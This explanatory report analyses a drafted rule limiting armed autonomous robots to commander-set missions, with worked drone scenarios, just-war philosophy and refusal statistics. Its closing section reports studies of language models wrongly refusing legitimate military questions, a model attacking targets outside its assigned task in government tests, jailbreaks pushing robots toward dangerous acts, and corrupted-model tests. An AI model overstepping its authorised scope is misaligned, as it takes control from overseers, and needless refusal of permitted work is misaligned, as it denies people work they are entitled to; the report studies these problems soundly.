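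Under the drafted rule, whether the drones may attack depends on what the brigade wrote. If the target class was "tanks in this area before ten", they may attack. If it was "the formation at the crossroads", they must hold fire and report, because that formation no longer exists. They may not treat the narrow description as the broad one, even though the commander would probably have agreed to the broad one if asked. Asking her would have given her a chance to consider who else drives tracked vehicles in the area, such as farmers.

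**Expiry** keeps an armed robot from becoming like a landmine, which stays dangerous long after the soldiers who laid it have gone home. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover mines. The army still has to decide what happens to the robot when its time runs out. If the robot is to destroy itself, the army needs to choose a safe place for that in advance, as Deveraux suggests, because a drone that blows itself up over a market would kill shoppers even though it had kept to its mission.

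### Firing and stopping

An order to fire has to pass every test in the formula, while an order to stop has to pass only one. The requirements differ because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences and harm different people. If the robot wrongly fires, it kills people who had no part in the decision, and that can't be undone. Wrongly stopping can also kill, because the tank the robot spared may then shell a platoon. But the captain can reverse an order to stop in seconds, and her side has other weapons.

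There is also a legal reason for the robot to obey an order to stop shooting at the enemy. The laws of war never require an attack on a combatant, so stopping will hardly ever break the law. But if the robot were guarding a refugee camp from a militia, a corrupt officer could order it to stop and leave the refugees defenceless. The rule would still make it obey him, because a robot that decides for itself when to ignore an order to stop is more dangerous in most other situations.

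The Department of Defense requires clear procedures for deactivating these weapons and the ability to disengage any that behave in unintended ways. The drafted clause adds that nothing in the mission can override an order to stop, even when the robot is behaving as its makers intended and the captain has merely changed her mind.

The rule could give more people the power to stop the robot than to make it fire. Arkin's design requires two people to override a block on the weapon but only one to stop it from firing. An army could go further and let any soldier in the company stop the robot, since a private beside it may be the one who sees a child in the line of fire.

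The order still has to be authentic. If the robot stopped for anyone who shouted at it, the enemy could cross the bridge by shouting at it to stop. The robot should treat the words and gestures of people who have no authority over it as evidence of whether an attack would be lawful. If a farmer runs up yelling that there are children in the barn, the robot should hold its fire while the lawfulness of attacking the barn is in doubt. If an enemy soldier raises his hands to surrender, *L* is false.

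### Signing the orders in advance

The rule takes the mission as given, so much of the protection depends on the people who set the mission's area, times and other terms. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes setting these terms in an *advance control directive*, modelled on the advance care directive used in hospitals. A patient uses an advance care directive to record which treatments she would refuse if she later became unable to speak for herself. A commander would likewise write an advance control directive before sending a weapon where nobody can supervise it.

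Supervision can fail even when the radio works. Some machines act too fast for a person to follow, others do so little for so long that the person watching stops paying attention, and a swarm does too many things at once. Devitt would have the commander sign only after rehearsing in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. The simulation would run at a human pace, with fast systems slowed down and slow ones sped up.

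She suggests nine kinds of content for the document:

- the machine's capabilities and weak points
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs
- the types of mission and their parameters
- the legal obligations that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for what
- safety procedures
- what to do with a damaged machine
- the records it must keep for later review

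The machine can't reconsider the agreement or depart from the actions it authorises. In the field, it compares what its sensors detect with the conditions in the document. Devitt leaves the legal and operational limits to each state. Her directive could supply the contents of *M*, and it would make the commander think about them in advance, with a lawyer present.

Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. War is no more predictable. She answers that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they can plan for, which is a reason to keep missions short and small.

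She also recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. She concludes that commanders and their machines must be agile, which is hard to reconcile with a machine that can't depart from its directive. Under the drafted rule, the robot can only report that the facts have changed, so the agility has to come from people, who can replace the mission.

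The comparison with patients also fails on consent. A patient signs to accept risks to her own body. Devitt considers the objection that commanders risk nothing by signing, and replies that they risk legal blame and lasting guilt. But the people who live under the drone risk more than that, and they have not signed. A commander's attitude to risk is therefore a poor guide to how much danger those people should face. The law has to set the minimum protection, and the commander's preferences should count only where they are stricter.

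In one of Devitt's examples, an uncrewed vessel passes a stranded ship with civilians on board and could help them if it revealed its position. She wants commanders to answer for what their machines do and fail to do. The drafted rule covers only force, so it would neither require the vessel to help nor forbid it from helping.

### Who may set a mission?

Deveraux criticizes Directive 3000.09 for using the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times, most importantly in requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without ever explaining what a commander has to do before launching an autonomous weapon. The monograph proposes four principles to fill the gap.

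| Deveraux's principle | What the army would do | Its counterpart in the drafted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Train and certify the people who plan for and operate the weapon | None, though a mission is only as good as its author's grasp of the weapon |
| Authority | Lay down which level of command may release which weapon | Whose orders count as authentic, and who may replace the mission |
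| Restrictions | Make planners fill in a checklist of flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and time without human contact | The mission limits |
| Accountability | Investigate unintended attacks and share the lessons, perhaps in a database like the one for aviation mishaps | The robot's reports |

All four principles apply to people. Deveraux argues that humans always control an autonomous weapon, because they design it, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. If a trained staff has planned a lawful attack, launching the weapon is an exercise of appropriate human judgment, whatever the operator can do afterwards. The drafted rule also relies on this planning, but not on planning alone, because planners can't take account of a man who surrenders after the launch.

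In one of the monograph's imaginary missions, drones hover over a road that the enemy needs for its supplies, and attack if they see three or more vehicles together or a bulk fuel carrier. This target class is precise and easy to program, but three vehicles together could also be an aid convoy, and the fuel could be for a hospital's generators. If the mission's bounds were the only limit, the drones would attack both. Another mission is safer because the drones attack only armoured or tracked vehicles inside a marked boundary, and the commander can switch them off to let other traffic through.

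The two approaches differ most in an emergency. Deveraux holds that soldiers need less certainty about their targets when the enemy is overrunning them, and would let a unit in that position stop supervising its drones and concentrate on fighting. The law makes some allowance for such pressure, since it requires only feasible precautions. Under the drafted rule, planners could write a lower threshold of certainty for emergencies into the mission, within the law, and specify who may declare an emergency. But the robot couldn't decide on its own to lower the threshold when the battle was going badly.

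### Six orders on a valley road

Suppose a colonel sends an armed drone to keep enemy tanks from reaching the bridge. She sets these limits:

- **Area:** the valley road from the quarry to the river, and 500 metres on either side
- **Time:** 05:00 to 08:00
- **Target class:** tanks and other tracked armoured vehicles
- **Civilian-harm ceiling:** no attack with more than a 2 per cent chance of killing or injuring a civilian

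A captain may order attacks inside these limits, but only the colonel may change them.

The ceiling partly replaces the proportionality rule, which sets no numerical limit that a programmer could use. The colonel and her lawyers have judged that stopping a tank on its way to the bridge justifies a 2 per cent risk to civilians, so the drone has to estimate only the risk and not the military advantage. The legal test still applies below the ceiling because their judgement won't suit every tank. Destroying one that has broken down for good may bring so little military advantage that even a 1 per cent risk is excessive.

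The risk also accumulates. If the drone makes ten attacks, each with exactly a 2 per cent risk of harming a civilian, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one attack harms a civilian is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. A careful colonel would also limit the total risk for the whole morning.

| Time | Order | What the drone finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:40 | The captain: destroy the tank at the quarry gate | Every condition holds | Attacks |
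| 06:10 | The captain: destroy the tank beside the farmhouse | People in the yard, and a 20 per cent chance of hitting one | Holds fire and reports the people |
| 06:35 | A major with a valid code: destroy the tanks refuelling in the next village | The village is 3 kilometres outside the area | Holds fire and reports the limit |
| 07:05 | The captain: destroy the tank by the culvert | The crew is standing on it with hands raised | Holds fire and reports the surrender |
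| 07:30 | The captain: cease fire | A tank in its sights that meets every other condition | Stops |
| 08:02 | The captain: resume, and destroy the tank on the last bend | The mission ended two minutes ago | Holds fire and reports the expiry |

At the farmhouse, the captain can wait until the tank drives on. The rule leaves open whether the drone should then attack at once, because her order still stands, or ask her again. Asking is safer if the radio works, since she may have sent a patrol to the farm in the meantime. The colonel should settle this before the drone takes off.

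The major outranks the captain, and the tanks in the village may be lawful targets. He still can't send the robot there, because only the colonel can change its area. He can ask her for a new mission, but her staff would then have to find out who lives near the fuel pumps. That might take 20 minutes, and the tanks might leave. The delay is a real drawback, but the staff's review is the check that was missing when the major could send the robot wherever he liked.

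Only the legal test protects the crew at the culvert. Their tank fits the mission's limits on class, place and time, and the civilian-harm ceiling doesn't count them because they are soldiers. Once they have walked clear, the drone may destroy the tank.

The captain doesn't have to explain her order to cease fire. She may have heard about a truce, or she may no longer want to fight. If the mission overrode orders, the drone would keep attacking, because its mission is to stop tanks and there is one in front of it.

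The drone's refusal of the last order is the hardest to defend. Nothing about the tank changed at eight, and in a few minutes it will be on the bridge. But the colonel may have chosen eight for a reason that the captain doesn't know. Perhaps the valley's families or her own side's tanks are due to leave by that road then. If she had no such reason, she can extend the mission with one message, provided she is awake and the radio works. The drone would also have to refuse an order at 07:59 if its missile would land after eight, because the formula applies to the time of impact.

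The drone carries out only one of the five orders to fire. Nearly all of these orders test a limit, so it should refuse less often in real use, but that would be little comfort to a captain who had lost the bridge to the last tank because of a refusal.

### In what sense is the rule moral?

To apply the legal test, the drone needs categories for civilians, the wounded and people who are surrendering, so the test gives the rule moral content. The ceiling does too, because it refers to civilian harm. The area and the time limit contain no moral terms, and a colonel planning a massacre could set the same ones.

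Whether the results are morally acceptable depends on how accurately the drone identifies what its camera records and on the colonel's decisions. If the drone misidentifies the crew's raised hands at the culvert as an attempt to reach a hatch, it will kill them even though the rule forbids it. The area and time limits improve the results because they keep the drone where someone has considered who might be present.

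The drone has no moral motives, but the captain can act on hers by ordering it to stop. The enemy soldier washing in the river is a lawful target, so the legal test doesn't protect him, and if the mission allows fire at enemy soldiers, the mission's limits don't either. If the captain sees him, feels sorry for him and tells the drone to leave him alone, her pity will save his life, even though the drone will hold its fire only because her code is valid.

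## Where would such a rule fail?

The drafted rule does not depend on why the enemy's tanks are heading for the bridge. They may be invading, or they may be coming to take back a town that the colonel's own army captured when it invaded last week. In either case, the drone would destroy the tank at the quarry gate and spare the crew at the culvert.

### A lawful robot in an unjust war

On the traditional view of just war, this is not a defect. *The Ethics of Killing in War* (McMahan, 2004) quotes the philosopher Michael Walzer's claim that soldiers can fight an unjust war "in strict accordance with the rules". Walzer thinks soldiers on both sides have the same moral standing. In a passage reprinted in Open University's *The moral equality of combatants*, he describes a soldier who sees his enemies as "poor sods, just like me", trapped in a war they didn't make. Each may try to kill the other,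 but neither may shoot a man who is trying to surrender.

In another extract from the Open University course, Walzer considers the hard case of Erwin Rommel, one of Hitler's generals. In October 1942 Hitler ordered his troops to kill at once any enemy soldiers they met behind German lines, and Rommel burned the order. Walzer is sure Rommel deserves praise for this. But it would be odd to praise him for sparing prisoners if all his other killing was murder, so Walzer concludes that soldiers are responsible for how they fight, not for the war itself.

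A robot under the drafted rule would be a mechanical Rommel. It would spare prisoners and carry on with the invasion. (Walzer's argument doesn't fully carry over to a machine. He thinks soldiers may kill partly because they are victims of the war too, which a robot is not. If anyone has that permission, it is the officer who sends the robot.)

McMahan, in *On the Moral Equality of Combatants*, denies that the two sides are morally equal. If a stranger attacks you, fighting back doesn't give him a right to hit you. A soldier defending her country against an unjust invasion is in the same position, so an invader who shoots her kills an innocent person, even though she is in uniform. The invader's attacks can't be proportionate either, because progress towards a wrongful conquest is not a good that could outweigh her death. If *L* in the formula stood for morality instead of the law, *L* would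 be false for practically every shot the invaders' drone could take.

Some defenders of the moral equality of soldiers compare them to boxers, who agree to let each other throw punches. McMahan answers that people forced to fight by an invasion haven't agreed to anything, and that conquest also harms people outside both armies. If he is right, defenders aren't bound to invaders by the contract Skerker and colleagues describe, in which soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked.

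A better defence of the obedient robot rests on how institutions work. A jailer doesn't release a prisoner because he personally thinks she is innocent, and an army would struggle to function if every private held his own inquiry into the war. McMahan accepts that such roles can bind people, but he thinks soldiers lack the jailer's reason to defer, because trials are designed to be more reliable than one person's opinion and governments have no comparable procedure for deciding on war. Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, says that McMahan and his allies have radically undermined Walzer's defence of the equality of combatants, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several attempts to give that equality firmer foundations. International law still treats combatants as equals, as Walzer does, and the robot follows that law.

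Engineers could try to have the robot judge whether the war is just. McMahan lists warning signs that a soldier can notice, such as fighting in a foreign country that has invaded nobody, against people whom the local population shelters. A robot could detect some of this, and could use its satellite receiver to determine which country it was in. But the government that started the war would also control the software, and would be very unlikely to define "just" in a way that excluded its own war.

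A cruder limit might work better. A legislature could confine armed robots to its own country's territory until it votes to release them, and the robots would need no theory of justice to obey. This would do little where the legislature defers to the executive, and McMahan notes that American presidents easily obtained authorisation from Congress for the wars in Vietnam and Iraq.

Replacing soldiers with robots would also remove a check on unjust wars, because some soldiers refuse to take part in them. A group of Israeli soldiers refused to join the invasion of Lebanon in 1982, and another group refused 20 years later to serve in the occupied territories. McMahan sees no sign that either refusal reduced Israel's ability to fight wars of defence. He wants armies to allow such refusals, with penalties to deter shirkers, but the drafted rule has no equivalent provision.

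Robots may also make war more tempting by reducing deaths on the side that uses them. Lin and colleagues reply that the conditions for a just war stay the same whatever the weapons, and that the objection would count equally against better armour. Both points are true, but politicians may take those conditions less seriously when none of their own soldiers die. Roff (2015) goes much further in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality*, arguing that even the clearest war of self-defence would be impermissible if a state fought it with autonomous weapons. Asaro argues more modestly, in Dabringer's book, that more ethical robots won't by themselves produce more ethical wars, because people still have to ask whether each war is just.

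### A crime in pieces

A robot can keep the rule and still contribute to a crime if it sees only part of the plan. In an example from Lin and colleagues, one robot places dynamite, another attaches a cord, and a third lights the cord. A version of Asimov's First Law that forbids only known harm would permit this, because none of the three robots knows what the explosion will do.

The drafted rule handles this case better, because a robot that doesn't know what it is attacking has to hold fire. Lighting a fuse is a use of force, so the third robot must establish what the dynamite will destroy. The rule works only if the robot recognises the cord as a fuse, and it may not if the order is "light the end of that string".

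A commander can also split the force among several robots. Three drones might each destroy one supporting wall of a warehouse with flats above it. Each could correctly estimate that the flats would survive its own missile, but together the three missiles would bring the building down.

She might avoid force altogether. Say she wants to starve a village. One robot closes the north road because of mines, another closes the south road, and a third shuts down the pumping station for repairs. The laws of war forbid starving civilians, but no robot has fired a shot, and the drafted rule covers only force.

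Engineers could narrow this gap by having the robots share a record of their tasks. A program at headquarters could then flag a building with three attacks planned on it, or a village with no open roads and no water. Lin and colleagues expect robots working in teams to need their own chain of command, and warn that more complexity creates more opportunities for error. The shared record would also omit anything people do, so if a corporal shut off the village's pump by hand, it would show only two closed roads. Human accomplices have the same difficulty, like a clerk who types a list of names without knowing its purpose, and the person who divided up the plan is the most likely to know all of it.

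### Missions without edges

The colonel can also write a mission so broad that it rules out almost nothing. If it permits attacks on "any hostile person in the province, until further notice, at any risk to civilians", *M* is true for almost every shot. The legal test still applies, but the robot has to apply it in places where nobody has tested its sensors or considered who lives there. Sparrow conceded a case for autonomous targeting only in restricted settings, and a whole province is too broad to count as one.

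Some broad permissions seem easier to defend. Lin and colleagues discuss "kill boxes", zones of heavy fighting where an army loosens its rules of engagement because it presumes that noncombatants have fled. They also consider robot sentries that would presume any trespasser to be an enemy, provided there were enough safeguards to keep out, say, a wandering child. They compare the risk to that of a guard dog, but a dog seldom kills. A mission that presumes people are enemies also makes them targets because of where they are, whereas the First Additional Protocol requires attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian to treat him as one.

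An army could cap the area of a mission, but area is a poor measure of danger. A three-hour mission across ten square kilometres of valley, with two civilians per square kilometre, exposes them to 60 person-hours of risk. A thirty-minute mission in a town square a hundredth of that size, with 2,000 people in it, exposes them to 1,000 person-hours. A cap on person-hours would rule out the mission in the square and still let a navy hunt submarines across a large, nearly empty stretch of sea. Someone outside the colonel's command should supply the population figures, because an officer who wants a wide mission has a reason to underestimate them.

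### Four refusals in five

Even with a sensible mission and an honest colonel, a robot that tests orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones. Take 1,000 orders, of which 5 are unlawful. The robot's test catches 90 per cent of the unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the lawful ones. (The figures are invented.)

| | Refused | Carried out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful orders | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
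| Lawful orders | 19.9 | 975.1 | 995 |
| All orders | 24.4 | 975.6 | 1,000 |

Of the 24.4 refusals, 19.9 (82 per cent) are mistaken. Unlawful orders are so rare that mistaken refusals outnumber them, as with the vehicle detector.

Such a test will look broken to a captain. If she has an override, she will learn to use it, because using it is usually right. If she uses it every time, all five unlawful orders go ahead and the test has only delayed them. Lin and colleagues compare unauthorised overrides with the danger that a rogue officer takes control of nuclear weapons, and see nothing unique in the problem. But officers whose robots refuse like this would get regular practice at overriding them, whereas no army routinely overrides its nuclear safeguards.

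A second officer could review each refusal. Suppose he overrules 90 per cent of the mistaken refusals but also 20 per cent of the correct ones. About 18 lawful orders then go ahead after a delay, along with 0.9 more unlawful ones. Of the 5.6 refusals that stand, 3.6 (nearly two-thirds) are correct. This is a large improvement, but it depends on his staying alert, and he may start overruling every refusal after a month of reviewing cases in which the robot mistook goats for children.

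Improving the test itself would be hard. For at least half of its refusals to be correct, the robot could wrongly refuse no more than about one lawful order in 220, instead of one in 50.

The share of refusals that are mistaken also depends on how often an army's officers give unlawful orders. If 100 of the 1,000 orders were unlawful, the same test would refuse 90 of them and 18 lawful ones, so five refusals in six would be correct. The test would therefore seem least reliable to officers who rarely give unlawful orders. Its refusals would be correct most often in an army whose commanders give many unlawful orders, and those commanders have the strongest reason to remove it.

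The test may still be worth having. Most fire alarms are false too, and people still install them. If a typical mistaken refusal delays a lawful attack by two minutes while the captain checks an empty yard, stopping four or five crimes is worth 20 such delays. If the refusals come during an ambush, they may get a platoon killed. The drafted rule has no override for the legal test, so when the robot gets the law wrong, the captain can only correct its facts, find another weapon or call off the attack.

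### What an enemy could do with the rule

An enemy will study what makes the robot hold fire. The colonel's drone won't attack if the risk to civilians exceeds 2 per cent, so a tank commander who learns this will park beside a farmhouse at every stop, or make the farmer's family ride on the hull. Human gunners who obey the law face the same tactic. The law forbids using civilians as shields, but it still protects civilians who are used this way.

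A fixed ceiling is easier to exploit than a gunner's judgement because the enemy can find out exactly how many civilians he needs nearby to prevent an attack. An army can keep the number secret, and the colonel can accept a higher risk to civilians for an important tank, within the law. She can also block the road instead of attacking the tank. But under any rule that gives weight to civilians' lives, an enemy without scruples gains something by bringing civilians along.

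The robot is also worth capturing. If it holds fire while a group of teenagers throws a tarpaulin over it, it may end up in the enemy's workshop. Lin and colleagues point out that an army can often trap a robot intact, whereas a tank or aircraft usually takes heavy damage first. They estimate that a robot costs from $100,000 to millions of dollars, and ask how practical it is to deny such a machine self-defence.

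Opinio Juris' *The Ethically Ideal Autonomous Battlefield Robot as Ethically Ideal Human Soldier* (2008) raises the more basic question of whether a robot, which lacks a person's moral worth, should give its own survival any weight against harm to civilians. Its survival seems to deserve very little. But the enemy could use a captured robot to attack people, and their safety matters a great deal. A mechanism that disables the gun and erases the codes when someone seizes the robot would address much of that worry without anyone shooting the teenagers.

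The drafted rule makes "stop" the easiest order to give, and so the easiest to abuse. Lin and colleagues warn that a kill switch could become a key vulnerability. If any private can stop the robot, an enemy who captures one private's radio can stop it too, then jam the order to resume. Engineers could change the codes every hour, or make a private's order lapse after ten minutes unless an officer confirms it. But a genuine order would also lapse if no officer confirmed it. If a private sees a child in the line of fire, stops the robot and is killed before an officer confirms his order, the robot may start firing again with the child still there.

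Jamming has the opposite effect on a robot with a general order to attack. If the captain agrees to a truce at 07:30 and jamming blocks her cease-fire order, the drone keeps destroying tanks until 08:00. Headquarters could send a signal every few minutes, and the robot could hold fire if ten minutes passed without one. But then an enemy with a good jammer could stop every robot in the valley from firing by blocking that signal.

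The army has to choose between these failures, and the right choice depends on what the robot shoots at. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships can fire at incoming missiles without a human's approval. Lin and colleagues suggest that its benefits clearly outweigh its risks because it is a last defence against an imminent threat. If the radio fails, such a gun should probably keep working, but a robot that shoots at people in a village should stop.

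### When holding fire kills

The rule treats holding fire as the safer mistake, but sometimes it isn't. Suppose a robot guards a refugee camp and may fire at attackers within 300 metres. Militiamen stop a group of families on the road 400 metres away and begin to shoot them. The robot has a clear shot, but under the rule it holds fire, reports the limit and records the killings.

An army that put the robot there to protect refugees has a poor defence if it says that the militia, not the army, is committing the murders. The army could write the mission better, for example by letting the robot fire at anyone shooting at civilians within a kilometre, but that only helps with dangers somebody has foreseen. A mission to "prevent atrocities" would cover unforeseen dangers too, but it would bring back the trouble with Asimov's Zeroth Law, and any officer could justify an attack by calling it a rescue.

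McMahan's account of soldiers partly supports the stricter rule. He thinks they should generally refuse to fight in an unjust war but shouldn't fight a just one without orders. His reason for requiring orders is largely pragmatic, since war is too serious to begin without institutional checks. He allows rare exceptions, and thinks volunteers, including soldiers on leave, could rightly have fought to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994. The drafted rule leaves such cases to people, who may not arrive in time.

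Uncertainty makes these cases harder. Suppose a man walks towards a queue of 20 people with something under his coat, and the robot estimates an 80 per cent chance that it is a bomb. If the bomb would kill everyone in the queue, holding fire would lead to 16 innocent deaths on average (0.8 × 20), while firing would lead to 0.2, because there is a 20 per cent chance that the man is innocent. A robot that held fire whenever it had any doubt would be making a terrible mistake here, if its estimate was sound.

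But if the robot simply compared expected deaths, it would fire whenever 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of a bomb. That puts the threshold at 1 in 21, and near it the robot would shoot about 20 innocent men for every bomber. An army could reasonably accept less certainty when other people are in immediate danger, but the legal requirement of a reasonable belief should keep the threshold far above 1 in 21.

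### A robot with perfect equipment

If a robot's sensors never misread a scene, nobody could steal its codes and its radio always worked, then forged orders, jamming and refusals based on mistaken facts would no longer be problems. Such a robot would also avoid accidents like the one in October 2007, when a semi-autonomous South African cannon malfunctioned and killed nine friendly soldiers. No rule about orders prevents such a malfunction. Engineers can only approach this standard because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a robot may run on millions of lines of code and no test can reproduce every battlefield.

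A robot that followed the rule perfectly would still fight for an aggressor. It would accept a mission that covered the whole province, and it would close one road without knowing what the corporal was doing at the pump. It could count the children on each tank exactly, but someone would still have to decide how much danger to them was too much. It would hold fire while the militiamen killed the families on the road.

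Letting the robot decide when to depart from its orders and limits might save those families. But if it could set aside the 300-metre limit whenever it judged the reason good enough, it could also set aside an order to stop. The captain would then have to persuade the robot to stop firing, and if its judgement was wrong, people could die while she tried.

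## Do present AI systems keep to such limits, and who sets them?

A limit protects people only if engineers can build it into the machine. In 2009 that looked hopeless for Asimov's laws because they were written in English, as the roboticist whom Singer quoted had complained. Engineers can now give a robot rules in English, and its software will take them into account, but this does not guarantee that the robot will follow them.

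### Rules in plain English

A language model continues the text it receives, and some models also accept pictures. Such a model can plan a robot's actions. It receives a camera image and a person's instruction, and produces a next step such as "pick up the cup", which other software turns into movement. Engineers give the robot rules by putting them at the top of the text that the model receives before each decision. Researchers call a list of such rules a constitution. Engineers don't have to write code that defines "child" or "fragile", because the model has already learned roughly how people use these words.

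In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had models write the rules too. They started from pictures of robots and people doing everyday jobs in homes and offices. A model proposed a change that would make each scene dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote instructions for the new scene, some sensible and some not, along with rules that would exclude the bad ones. A picture with a chainsaw led to a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

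The team built a test from these scenes, from injury reports by American hospitals, and from ethical dilemmas, some of them out of science fiction. People voted on whether instructions were undesirable, and the researchers counted how often the model's verdict agreed with theirs. (They named the test ASIMOV. DARPA's programme of that name is a different project.)

The study compared 339 constitutions in two conditions. In the normal condition, the model judged each instruction. In the adversary condition, the model was also told that its sense of good and bad was reversed, but that it must still keep strictly to its constitution. The adversary condition imitates a robot whose model someone has corrupted.

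| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Agreement with people, normal | Agreement, adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline result, 84.3 per cent, is the average in the last row. If the model is behaving normally, even the best constitution raises its accuracy by only four percentage points, and it still misjudges about one instruction in eight. The rules help far more when someone has corrupted the model, but part of that improvement comes from the wording of the test. The researchers asked a model with a constitution whether an instruction broke the rules, but asked a model without one whether the instruction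 was undesirable, a question that a model with reversed values will answer backwards.

A model also wrote the amendments. It looked for a case where a rule gave a bad result, then reworded the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's First Law seems to forbid a robot surgeon from cutting a patient open, so the model changed it into a duty to minimise harm. Amendment improved several of the generated constitutions but made Asimov's laws perform worse, perhaps because "minimise harm" leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it.

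Sermanet and colleagues suspect that specific rules work best when a model has been corrupted. A model can apply "Do not exit the fenced area" without a sense of right and wrong, so reversing its values makes little difference. If they are right, mission limits suit these systems well. A corrupted model could still apply "nothing beyond 300 metres", but it could easily reverse the meaning of "no excessive harm to civilians".

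An army couldn't use these constitutions unchanged. One includes the rule "I shall not follow orders that are unethical or harmful". Every order to shoot somebody is harmful, so an armed robot with that rule would be as useless as one with Asimov's First Law. The researchers expect people to review and edit the rules for each setting.

In a live demonstration, the model concluded that nobody should cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It interpreted the rule correctly but applied it to the wrong thing. On a battlefield, the same mistake could lead a robot to treat a bunker as a protected building or a man's spade as a weapon.

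Sermanet and colleagues also tested a second model as a check on the first. Other researchers had found ways to trick robots run by language models into dangerous acts. The team took seven driving cases of this kind, such as a command to hit a pedestrian, and asked a separate model whether each command was acceptable. It judged five of the seven correctly with no constitution or special prompting, and all seven with the best constitutions. The arrangement resembles Arkin's governor. But seven cases is a small sample, and the team assumed that nobody had tampered with the second model.

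A constitution doesn't help if the robot has false information about what it is doing. In the researchers' example, someone tells a robot to deliver the bomb on its back, calling it a cake.

### Refusing, knowing and doing

These were civilian rules, and the model only had to give a verdict. Other researchers have tested language models on military matters, and the results depend heavily on the task.

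Models do best when a request is openly criminal, like a manifestly unlawful order. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the laws of war, such as advice on attacking civilians. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and that GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than 98 per cent. Some refused in a few words, while others cited the law. The framework also warns that such refusals are fragile and may not last through long exchanges or when a model acts more independently.

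Models also know the rules fairly well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. It reports scores from 81 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 95 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The models were weaker on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners.

One of the questions describes an attack likely to kill or injure 15 civilians in return for a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm isn't excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without having any idea whether 15 is excessive, which is what a robot would have to decide. (Language models also drafted the questions, though people checked them against the source texts.)

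Models do worse when they have to choose an action themselves. In Drinkall's simulated crises, GPT-4o and the two other models breached the principle of distinction at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. GPT-4o broke this rule without being asked to, even though it refused nearly every open request to break the law and scored 95 per cent on a test of the rules. The comparison is rough because the studies used different prompts and perhaps different versions of the model, but it fits Li and colleagues' conclusion that most violations happen when a model fails to recognise that a rule applies. On a battlefield, a model has to recognise the relevant rule without an exam question to identify it.

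Li and colleagues found that models broke the law less often if they wrote out their reasoning before recommending an action. That is encouraging for planners at headquarters, but a robot under fire may not have time to reason this way. The models also made much worse decisions when the researchers removed some of the information about a scenario, and a robot on a real battlefield would always be missing some.

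Models also wrongly refuse legitimate military questions. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans, all of kinds that soldiers commonly and legitimately ask. DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8 per cent of them, Claude 4.5 Opus 45.1 per cent, GPT 5.2 95.2 per cent and Nova 2 Lite 98.2 per cent. Some models also gave vague answers or changed the subject, in up to 21.3 per cent of cases.

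These figures are higher than the refusal rate a soldier would meet, because the veterans chose questions they expected models to refuse. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and so benefits if the public ones look unsuitable. They say a model must never refuse a soldier's legitimate question. That is reasonable for a question about how terrorists build their networks, but someone still has to decide which questions are legitimate.

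In Johns and colleagues' test, by contrast, no model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions, and the refusals seem to have depended on wording as much as content. Terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" apparently triggered some models' safeguards against violence, even though the questions were about the rules that restrain violence.

A rate of 1.7 per cent is close to the 2 per cent in the example of the 1,000 orders, where about four in five of the robot's refusals were mistaken. But nobody knows what rate a real robot would have, because none of these studies gave a model orders from a commander or connected it to a weapon.

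### Staying inside the task

Under a mission-bounded rule, a machine must also not widen its own task, and the most recent evidence on this is discouraging. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks with some of its safeguards switched off. In 29 per cent of the runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked to, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model did so in about 6 per cent. The same month, OpenAI shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

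These were general-purpose models working on a computer, not weapons, and they had far more ways to leave their task than a drone over a valley road does. But the tests show that a more capable model may be worse at keeping to its limits, so an army can't assume that better models will solve the problem.

An army could enforce some limits without relying on the model. A simple program that the model can't alter could use a satellite receiver and a clock to lock a drone's gun whenever the drone is outside its area or its mission has expired. The model then couldn't unlock the gun, however valuable it judged a target to be. This method doesn't work for the legal test, which involves judgements such as whether someone is surrendering.

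### A company against the Pentagon

A machine's limits may also come from the company that made it, and the company's customer may not want them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplied the US military but refused to let it use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses", according to PJ Media's commentary *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

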